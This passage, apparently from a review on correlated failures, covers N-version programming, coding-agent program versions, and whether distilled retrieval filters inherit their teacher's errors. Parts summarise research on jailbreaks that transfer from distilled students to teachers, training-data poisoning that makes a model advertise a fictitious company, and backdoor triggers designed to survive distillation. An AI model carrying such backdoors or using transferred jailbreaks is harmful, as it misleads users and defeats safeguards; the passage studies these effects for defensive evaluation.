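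Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used. The mistake caused at least 71 failures in each program, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times.

Neither mistake came from the specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. When they asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs fail together on difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and testing may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, leaving a higher proportion of shared faults in finished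 programs.

### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, criticized the experiment along with three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected to the student programmers, the lack of a prescribed development method, the 200-case acceptance test and the small scale of the problem. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, which found very few identical faults.

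In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while the programs in one of Kelly's experiments failed on 27%. They conceded that this comparison might be unfair, since Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. Their stronger answer was that the six-language study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. In Knight and Leveson's own data, many faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

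A later NASA experiment roughly tested the conjecture about method. Teams at four universities wrote its 20 programs, using a development method close to the one in the six-language study. The group that analysed the programs, which included Kelly, also rejected independence. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. The 1986 programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications.

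### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of extra versions but don't necessarily remove it. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions in parallel are more reliable than even a state-of-the-art single program, and cost-effective in the long run. Hatton also expected the advantage to grow with the required reliability.

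In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) checked that expectation against existing data. Among the 1986 programs, a single program failed on average 19 times as often as a majority vote of three. They then removed the worst programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The advantage of voting fell to a factor of 7 after four removals but later rose as high as 92, so the overall trend supported Hatton.

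The NASA data showed the opposite trend. Voting only halved the failure rate under the simulated operating conditions in which single programs were most reliable. It cut the failure rate by a factor of 64 under other conditions, in which single programs failed about 170 times as often. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that predicting which trend a project will follow is very difficult. An operator choosing between a better generator and an additional filter faces much the same uncertainty.

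### The 1986 specification in the hands of AI agents

Coding agents can produce extra versions of a program cheaply, which human teams never could. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch-interceptor specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models among them. They asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test, and Ron and colleagues ran those 48 on the same million inputs.

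Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 failed together too often for independence to be plausible. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 predicted under independence. The gap was much wider within each language, with 419 coincident failures in each, compared with predictions of 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. The overall prediction is higher than these because one program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined.

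Geometry was again the main problem. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that covers three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. This looks like a mistake in geometry, much like the ones the students made. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though, and they did find an ambiguity about angles.

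Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. About 68% of possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the technique is useful. But the average fell by a factor of only three, compared with nineteen for the students' programs, and much of the reduction probably came from outvoting the one very bad program. The other 47 programs averaged only 173 failures per million.

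### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification might be unusual. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They took five samples for each combination, or 900 programs per problem, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

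For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures fell on random tests. They divided the excess over the expected number by its standard deviation to get a score, $Z$. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share 0.9 failures on average, and $Z$ is 3 if they fail the same three. The average $Z$ on ordinary tests was 2.04, and on average 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. With ten tests, $Z$ is three times φ, so the average corresponds to a φ of about 0.7.

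On edge cases, the average $Z$ rose to 3.39, which Nogueira and colleagues interpret as stronger correlation on difficult inputs. Part of that rise is an artefact, because $Z$ grows with the number of tests even when φ stays the same. Going from ten tests to 21 would by itself raise $Z$ to about 3.0.

Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. By their estimate, this was a little over 40% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models helped more than mixing anything else:

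| What the programs shared or mixed | Measure | Shared | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent system (Ron and colleagues) | Pairs of faulty programs that failed on identical inputs (lower is better) | 65% | 55% |
| Language (Ron and colleagues) | Same | 63% | 55% |
| Model (Nogueira and colleagues) | Part of the possible gain that a vote of three achieved (higher is better) | 27% | 44% |
| Language (Nogueira and colleagues) | Same | 37% | 44% |
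| Prompt style (Nogueira and colleagues) | Same | 41% | 44% |

The agent experiment had only one program for each model and language, so it could not show how often a model repeats its own mistakes in the same language. The larger study could, and the effect of mixing models was greatest there. The effect also depended on which models were mixed. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged a $Z$ of only 0.80, while one pair of weak models reached 2.40.

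Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best mixed pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had 0.97. This result counts against Hatton's argument, at least for these models, which did not include the largest frontier systems. The result counts less against a retrieval filter, which cannot outvote the generator.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same underlying error of relying on totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs may therefore have a low φ on one set of tests and still share a weakness that other inputs would expose.

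### From program versions to a filter and a generator

As with other software, building a retrieval filter and a generator separately does not ensure that they will fail separately. Students on opposite sides of the United States made the same mistakes, and so did models from rival companies writing code in different languages. An operator who gets the filter and generator from different developers has some reason to hope that fewer of their failures will overlap, but still has to measure the overlap.

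The amount of overlap in these experiments does not carry over to filters and generators. All the programs did the same task, so a single misunderstanding about circles could cause the same error in many of them. A filter and a generator do different tasks in sequence, and a filter that is only a list of trusted websites cannot misread a page's argument. Zhang and colleagues' distilled selector is closer to the programs in these experiments, because both it and the generator draft an answer.

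The inputs also differ. Knight and Leveson drew theirs at random, and only about one in 800 made two or more of their 27 programs fail. Someone who plants documents can search for passages that make both the filter and the generator fail and, after finding one kind that works, plant only that kind. A low rate of joint failure on random inputs is therefore weak evidence about the rate under attack.

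## Experiments on what a distilled model inherits from its teacher

The programs in those experiments shared mistakes even though nobody had trained one on another's output. A distilled student learns from its teacher's output, errors included, so it has another reason to fail where the teacher fails. It also learns from what the teacher gets right, so it may make fewer mistakes overall but share a larger proportion of them with the teacher.

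A more accurate filter can leave users worse off. Suppose a filter trained without a teacher misses 20% of bad passages, the generator also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.2. Both miss 7.2% of bad passages. If distillation from the generator cuts the filter's misses to 15% but raises φ to 0.5, a test of the filter alone would show an improvement, even though the share of bad passages that both miss would rise to 10.1%.

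### Images made to fool the teacher

Early evidence came from image classifiers. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures altered slightly to make a particular network give a wrong answer. They used full access to a teacher network to make such images from 5,000 test pictures, and about 85% of them fooled the teacher. They then tested several students on the images that had fooled the teacher. One student had trained without a teacher, and the others had learned to imitate the teacher's output probabilities or its internal features.

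With ResNet-50 as the teacher and the smaller ResNet-18 as the student, the images fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. So distillation added about four to eight percentage points to an already large overlap. Two other pairs of networks showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, two designs that process images very differently.

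These figures could also arise if distillation made the students more vulnerable to adversarial images in general. To check this for a VGG-19 teacher and VGG-11 students, Ojha and colleagues made new adversarial images against an unrelated ResNet-18. Those images fooled the distilled and independent students about equally often, so the extra vulnerability was specific to images made against the distilled students' teacher.

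The same check matters for a retrieval filter. General fragility raises the filter's miss rate whichever generator it is paired with, which a tester can measure by running the filter alone. An inherited weakness may raise only φ and leave the miss rate unchanged, in which case a tester can detect it only by testing the filter together with its teacher. Distillation could cause general fragility in language models. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) cites experiments in which three forms of distillation all made models less safe.

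Students can also pick up reactions to inputs they never saw during distillation. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, and it gave the same answer to an altered picture as to the original 92.5% of the time. An independent student did so 71.3% of the time. A student that imitated the teacher's probabilities on unaltered pictures reached 82.1%, and its advantage over the independent student shrank considerably when the teacher had no colour training. A filter may therefore learn how its teacher reacts to planted documents even if its training passages contain none.

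### Agreement on wrong answers

Other experiments cast doubt on how much distillation passes on. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 small networks on images, audio and text. They compared each distilled student with two controls. One started from the same initial weights but trained without a teacher. The other was distilled in the same way, but with the teacher's output replaced by equal probabilities for every answer, which contain no information.

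In many set-ups, the distilled student resembled its teacher barely more than the controls did. The student with the uninformative target was often the most accurate, probably because the procedure discourages overconfidence. So a student's improvement after distillation is poor evidence that it has learned its teacher's judgment, good or bad.

When students came to resemble their teachers more than marginally, they did so mainly in the teachers' errors, and shared errors produce joint failures. In a tiny language model trained on Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by up to 10%, compared with just over 2% for its right answers. Some of this imbalance is expected, because any competent network already agrees with most of the teacher's right answers, which leaves less room for an increase.

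The effect depended on how closely the teacher's output followed the true labels. When image teachers had fitted their training data almost perfectly, distillation raised students' agreement with the teachers' wrong answers by only about 0.2%. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained teachers on distorted pictures, which made them more accurate on new images but left them further from the training labels. With these teachers, the increase was about 12%. A large language model that labels search results is probably more like the second set of teachers. Qwen3-32B scored only 70.3 out of 100 when Zhang and colleagues compared its selections with the marked evidence, so its output contains many errors that a student could copy.

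Smaller students copied less from their teacher. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened the student from a tenth of the teacher's width to its full width, the gain in agreement with the teacher grew about 2.4-fold on right answers and more than fivefold on wrong answers. This suggests an advantage for a small filter, although even a filter with 1.7 billion parameters is far larger than these networks.

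### Jailbreaks that defeat the student and then the teacher

For large language models, the most direct evidence concerns jailbreak transfer, in which a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards also gets past another's. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 10,329 adversarial prompts from an existing benchmark and collected ten answers to each. Another language model scored the answers from 0, for a safe or irrelevant reply, to 1, for fully harmful help. A prompt's strength against a model was the average score of its ten answers, and its success was the highest score.

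Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly the models represent text, using 10,000 harmless instructions so that training to refuse harmful requests would not affect the comparison. A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. For each instruction, they recorded the list at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers, and found the 100 other instructions with the closest lists. Each model thus has a set $G$ of links from instructions to their neighbours. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the number of links they have in common divided by the number that appear in either set:

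$$s(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

Two models that agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction would score 50/150, or 0.33. The measure can compare models of different sizes because it uses only which instructions are neighbours, not the numbers themselves. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

For each of the 190 pairs formed by the 20 models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against the other. They took the chance that a prompt that worked on the second model had been stronger against the first than a prompt that failed on the second, then averaged the results for the two directions. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of highly similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity did not guarantee protection. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, predictions improved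 more steadily with similarity.

Similar models often come from one developer and share training data, so this correlation could have other causes. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar by distillation. They trained Qwen-2.5 7B on answers from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B on answers from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B. The teachers answered 52,000 instructions, all harmless. The training data also included each student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safeguards.

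Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma teacher and its student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in training. After training, prompts that defeated the students worked better on the teachers, in all three pairs and at every level of strength Angell and colleagues examined. This held for both the benchmark prompts and new attacks optimised against the students. Training the students only on their teachers' harmless answers had still made them more useful for developing attacks on those teachers.

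This test reverses the direction of the one with images, where the attack began with the teacher. This direction matters most when a filter is distilled from the generator behind it, because the generator receives only passages that got past the filter. If distillation affects filters as it affected these students, it makes the generator more likely to fail on those passages. It could also help an attacker who has a copy of the filter but cannot query the generator, since passages that get past the copy would be more likely than average to mislead the generator.

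Applying this result to retrieval filters needs some caution. Angell and colleagues compared transfer to each teacher before and after distillation, but they do not report trying the same prompts on an unrelated third model, so part of the increase might come from prompts that work better on models in general. They also tested only three student-teacher pairs, with one training pass and one group of settings. Both student and teacher were answering requests, whereas a filter judges passages.

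When Angell and colleagues distilled a Llama model into a smaller Llama model, the similarity between them hardly changed. They suggest that the smaller models in a family are often already distilled from the larger ones or trained on the same data. If so, a filter built on Qwen3 1.7B may resemble Qwen3-32B before it is trained on any of the larger model's labels. Using labels from another company's model would then avoid copying Qwen3-32B's labels but leave much of the resemblance.

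Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers that operators can audit and upgrade separately from the main model. Operators can do that even with a classifier trained on the main model's output, so the recommendation doesn't settle whether the two will fail separately.

### Biases that pass on and triggers that mostly don't

Attackers can also create a weakness in the teacher that passes to the student through distillation. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) altered 25 of a teacher's 10,000 training examples to make the teacher advertise a fictitious company when summarising product reviews. The teacher did so in 69.4% of its summaries, and a smaller student trained on the teacher's text did so in 76.9%.

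Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as amplification, but the averages come from three runs each, with spreads of 9.8 and 7.2 points, so the difference may be chance. A second version of the attack, which used 50 altered examples and aimed to spread the advertising to as many tasks as possible, provides stronger evidence. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the company in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%. The student had generalized a habit that was fairly contained in the teacher. A filter might also generalize a teacher's preference for a certain kind of source, if that preference is visible in the labels.

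A backdoor is harder to pass on, because it only takes effect when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six models with existing backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of such requests, but every student complied with less than 6%. The triggers hardly ever occurred in the ordinary text used for distillation, so the students had almost no examples of the backdoored behavior to learn from.

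De Muri and colleagues then designed backdoors to survive distillation by choosing triggers whose parts are common in ordinary text even though the whole trigger is rare. In the main attack on safeguards, these worked on students up to about 60% of the time, but some of that success did not depend on the trigger. When a Llama 2 model taught a Mistral model, the student complied with 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it. Distillation had weakened the student's safeguards, and the trigger added nothing. A backdoor that made models reply in French depended much more on the trigger when passed between the same two models, with rates of 68.6% when the trigger was present and 3.3% when it was absent.

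The form of the training data also matters. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared students trained on sampled text with students trained on output probabilities. Sampled text contains only the words the teacher wrote, while output probabilities also include how likely the teacher was to write other words. The teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse ordinary requests at least 98.5% of the time when the trigger was present.

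Students trained on sampled text refused triggered requests 1.72% of the time on average, slightly less often than models with no such training (2.19%). Students trained on output probabilities refused 20.47% of the time, and one reached 85.5%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the gap appeared in both model families. Some triggers not designed to survive distillation also passed to students, at rates of up to 46%. That is well above what De Muri and colleagues found for older backdoors, although they too trained on output probabilities. The two experiments used different models and opposite behaviours, one refusing harmless requests and the other answering harmful ones, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

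Students inherited broader properties more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on the questions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Students trained on these teachers' sampled answers to unrelated questions improved on GPQA from 26.25% to 31.06% on average, and those trained only on number sequences improved to 29.42%. The number-sequence result is weaker than it looks, because a small student gained 3.54 points from the teacher trained on GPQA but also gained 2.02 from a teacher that was not. The difference was much larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the same student lost 2.56 points with the ordinary teacher and gained 6.31 with the one trained on that benchmark.

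The number sequences come from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard example, from Cloud and colleagues (2025). A developer instructs a teacher to be obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and starts to write like a cat lover. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper links the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so the effect may not occur with every kind of training.

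According to Mansurov and colleagues, subliminal learning also requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. This makes it less relevant to small filters, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters cannot have started from the weights of one with 32 billion. It would be a greater concern if an operator made the filter by fine-tuning a copy of the generator.

Training on text sampled from a teacher did not pass on backdoors, but in experiments by Angell and colleagues it was enough to make student models' weaknesses more like their teachers'. This is probably because a backdoor barely affects the rest of the model's behaviour, while an ordinary weakness comes from how the model represents text in general. A tendency to believe fluent, well-targeted falsehoods looks more like an ordinary weakness. If so, the backdoor results offer little reassurance about retrieval filters,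 though nobody has tested this by distilling a model and measuring how often planted documents fool it.

### From broad imitation to keep-or-drop labels

Most of these students learned from their teachers' whole answers or probabilities over many possible words. A filter may learn only from keep-or-drop labels, which contain at most one bit of information each. Such labels probably do less to make the filter represent text as its teacher does, but they contain the judgments that matter for joint failure, including any approval of a misleading passage.

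Zhang and colleagues' selector also learned to draft answers, so it imitated its teacher more broadly than a filter that only keeps or drops retrieved text would. But they trained it on sampled text, which makes it less likely to inherit a hidden trigger.

The closest controlled test of a narrow classifier comes from particle physics. Colliding protons produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists use classifiers to decide whether a jet came from a top quark. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled each of six teachers into each of five small students, making 30 pairs, and also trained each student without a teacher. The distilled students learned from each jet's true label and one number from the teacher, its estimated probability that the jet came from a top quark.

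All 30 distilled students were more accurate than the same students trained without a teacher, but each also repeated more of its teacher's mistakes, including some that no other teacher made. Input difficulty does not easily explain the mistakes unique to one teacher, because the other teachers should also have misclassified a jet that was hard for every classifier. So narrow supervision was enough to pass on particular errors.

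A filter trained only on a model's labels might copy more than these students did. Agarwal and colleagues weighted the teacher's estimates at 70% in training and the true labels at 30%, so the true labels could correct some of the teacher's errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students shared more of a teacher's errors as the teacher's weight increased. When a filter has only the teacher's labels, that weight is 100%. However, a yes-or-no label contains less information than a probability, since it doesn't show how certain the teacher was.

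A student can also go wrong at the same point as its teacher without making the same error. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes teachers trained to make mistakes in lists of item identifiers. One teacher cut its list short after the seventh item in 48% of cases, and with one distillation method its student did so in 25%. Another teacher sometimes put a particular made-up identifier in seventh place. Its student learned to depart from the real identifiers there, but not to write the teacher's made-up one. A similar partial copy would be enough for the filter and generator in a RAG system to fail together, because the filter only has to accept the passage that misleads the generator.

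The nearest example among AI safeguards is a family of small classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts as safe or as belonging to one or more of seven categories of harm. They trained much smaller models on these labels and tested all the models on prompts that the teacher had not labelled.

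| Model | Role | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Teacher | 26.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Student | 29.2% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | Student | 22.9% | 10.3% |

Of 5,761 harmful prompts, the teacher missed 1,520 and DistilBERT missed 1,319. These similar miss rates provide almost no evidence about whether the models missed the same prompts, because the totals alone allow any overlap from 0 to 1,319. If the misses were independent, we would expect the models to share about 348.

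The results by category suggest inheritance but don't establish it. The teacher and its students all did worst on sensitive information, harmful advice and nonviolent crime. So did a smaller version of Llama Guard, which had supplied only about 140 of the training labels. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that the cause is how the categories are defined rather than the size of the models. If so, the shared weakness would come from difficult inputs or the test's own labels rather than from inheritance. Testing this would require training the same students on labels from another source and seeing whether the pattern changed.

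Developers can correct a teacher's errors before a student learns them, at least when they know the right answer. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed that their teacher, Llama Guard, often failed to flag personal information, so they added the missing category to 1,711 prompts known to contain it. They also corrected or removed prompts that the teacher had labeled safe in two collections of harmful requests. One of the simplest students caught 48.7% of harmful prompts with the corrections and 47.8% without them, a difference within the noise. However, the corrections covered only a few percent of the training data and could not include errors that nobody had noticed.

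### What a direct test would have to measure

Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that measured how a generator and a filter distilled from it fail together. Such an experiment may exist under another description, but the case for inherited failure in RAG currently rests on analogy with image classifiers, jailbreaks and jets.

A direct test could borrow the unrelated network that Ojha and colleagues used as a control. Let $T$ be a generator and $F_T$ a filter trained on its labels. A second filter, $F_0$, has the same architecture and training passages but learns from human labels. An unrelated generator, $U$, completes the set. After running all four on the same bad passages, a tester could calculate

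$$\Delta = [\varphi(F_T,T) - \varphi(F_0,T)] - [\varphi(F_T,U) - \varphi(F_0,U)].$$

The first bracket is the increase in miss correlation, φ, when the filter learns from the generator it protects. The second is the increase for a generator that was not used in the training. If $F_T$ is only more fragile, or errs more often on passages that are hard for all models, φ should rise with both generators. Suppose φ rises from 0.30 to 0.50 with $T$ and from 0.30 to 0.35 with $U$. Then $\Delta$ is 0.15, and most of the increase with $T$ is specific to the teacher. The tester would also have to report the miss rates, which limit how high each φ can be.

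The test should also record how $T$ labels each passage when it acts as a judge. In the experiments with images, jailbreaks and jets, teacher and student performed the same task. In a RAG system, the filter learns from the teacher's judgments of passages, but the harm comes from the teacher's answers, and a model may reject a passage as a judge yet repeat its claims when answering a question. If that happens often, a filter that copies the teacher's judgments perfectly could still stop passages that would have misled the generator, but it would let through any that the teacher approves as a judge.

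## Surveys of shared errors across language models

An operator who worries about inherited errors can use a filter and a generator from different developers. Several groups have measured how many errors such models still share, mostly using exam questions and panels of AI judges. The overlap is large, and in some surveys it is nearly as large as the overlap between models from the same developer.

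### The same wrong answer from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected models' answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and the other Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). They counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly.

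Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would pick the same one 33% of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Some pairs of models were much more alike than their names suggest. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two. An operator who paired them for diversity would have gained very little.

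Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models from different developers. In a third data set, where 20 models rated job applicants, the effect of a shared developer was too small to tell from chance.

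These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both miss. They are not miss correlations (φ), because they don't measure how often the models miss the same questions. Two models could miss mostly different questions and still choose the same wrong option on the few they both miss.

Which wrong answer a model gives does matter when a filter drafts an answer before selecting passages, as Zhang and colleagues' distilled selector does. Kim and colleagues ran a similar check by using one model as a judge and grading other models against its answers, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer. In a RAG system, if the filter and the generator tend toward the same false answer, the filter is likely to keep a passage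 that states it, and the generator is likely to accept it.

### A score that corrects for accuracy

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. To find out whether their errors are alike, one has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing score with the form

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

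Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected of independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree in this sense on 82% of questions, so only agreement above 82% counts toward the score. When two models are equally accurate, the score equals φ.

The older score treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how sure each model was. Goel and colleagues changed both in a new version called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). They define $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the chance that the two models give the same answer, if each picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with $m$ options, the expected agreement becomes

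$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. With four options and an average of 80% for both models, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how closely nine judge models resembled the 39 models they judged. The judges marked written answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between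 resemblance and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. This held whether or not the two models came from the same developer. Goel and colleagues do not claim that resemblance causes the leniency, since testing that would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. A strong model from another developer is a more accurate filter than a weak one, but if this trend holds, its errors may also be more similar to the generator's.

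### How a wrong answer key makes good models look alike

Errors in the answer key could produce some of that trend. When the key is wrong, two good models will usually both give the correct answer, and the test will record a shared mistake.

Errors in the answer key can make two models' mistakes look correlated when they are independent, and the effect is larger for more accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and the models make their real mistakes independently. The measured correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.03 if each model is actually wrong on 30% of questions, 0.25 if each is wrong on 10%, and 0.69 if each is wrong on 2%.

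This effect was probably small in the survey by Goel and colleagues, where even Llama-3.1-70B got only about half of the questions right. It would be a serious problem in a survey of newer models that answer almost every question correctly. Kim and colleagues raise another problem, that some wrong options are almost right and better models may tend to choose them. RAG testers who plant false passages avoid most of these problems because they know which passages are false, but testers who label ordinary web pages as good or bad do not.

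### Nine judges with about two votes

AI judges do work closer to a filter's, because they read a text and give a verdict on it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges also labelled 1,000 pairs from another source and chose the more plausible of two explanations in each of 1,000 other items.

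On the first set, the average φ between two judges was 0.39. By the $n_{\text{eff}}$ formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. On the other two sets, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

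The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the first set, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised φ to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy. This is a discouraging sign for filters that write out a provisional answer first, although the judges' task was different.

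Sharing a developer made little difference to how strongly two models' errors correlated. The average φ was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The first figure is rough because the panel contained only two same-family pairs. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel fell to 1.93 effective votes. Kohli attributes this to the best judges making errors on the same hard items.

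Hard items alone could explain the whole pattern, without any shared defect, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Kohli tested this by sorting the pairs into three difficulty levels, based on how much the human labellers disagreed, and simulating independent judges at each level. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels.

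The test is limited because disagreement among people measures what is hard for people. A pair that people find easy might still be hard for any language model, and the simulation would count that difficulty as a shared defect. Disputed labels also account for some of the measured correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the labellers agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which implies an average φ of about 0.30 instead of 0.39.

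Kohli reports that panels of people do much better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Kohli simulated those panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool that also determined the correct answer. Using the same pool for both favours the human panels, so the real gap between people and models may be smaller.

### One model with three prompts, or seven models

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that used seven models from seven developers to check 12,726 product descriptions in four languages. Each model ran with three different prompts, making 21 judges. Each judge decided whether a description supported a stated fact, such as a laptop stand being silver, contradicted it, or did neither.

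The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. A within-family pair here is one model under two different prompts, so the two are more closely related than the sibling models on Kohli's panel. The average correlation over all pairs was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

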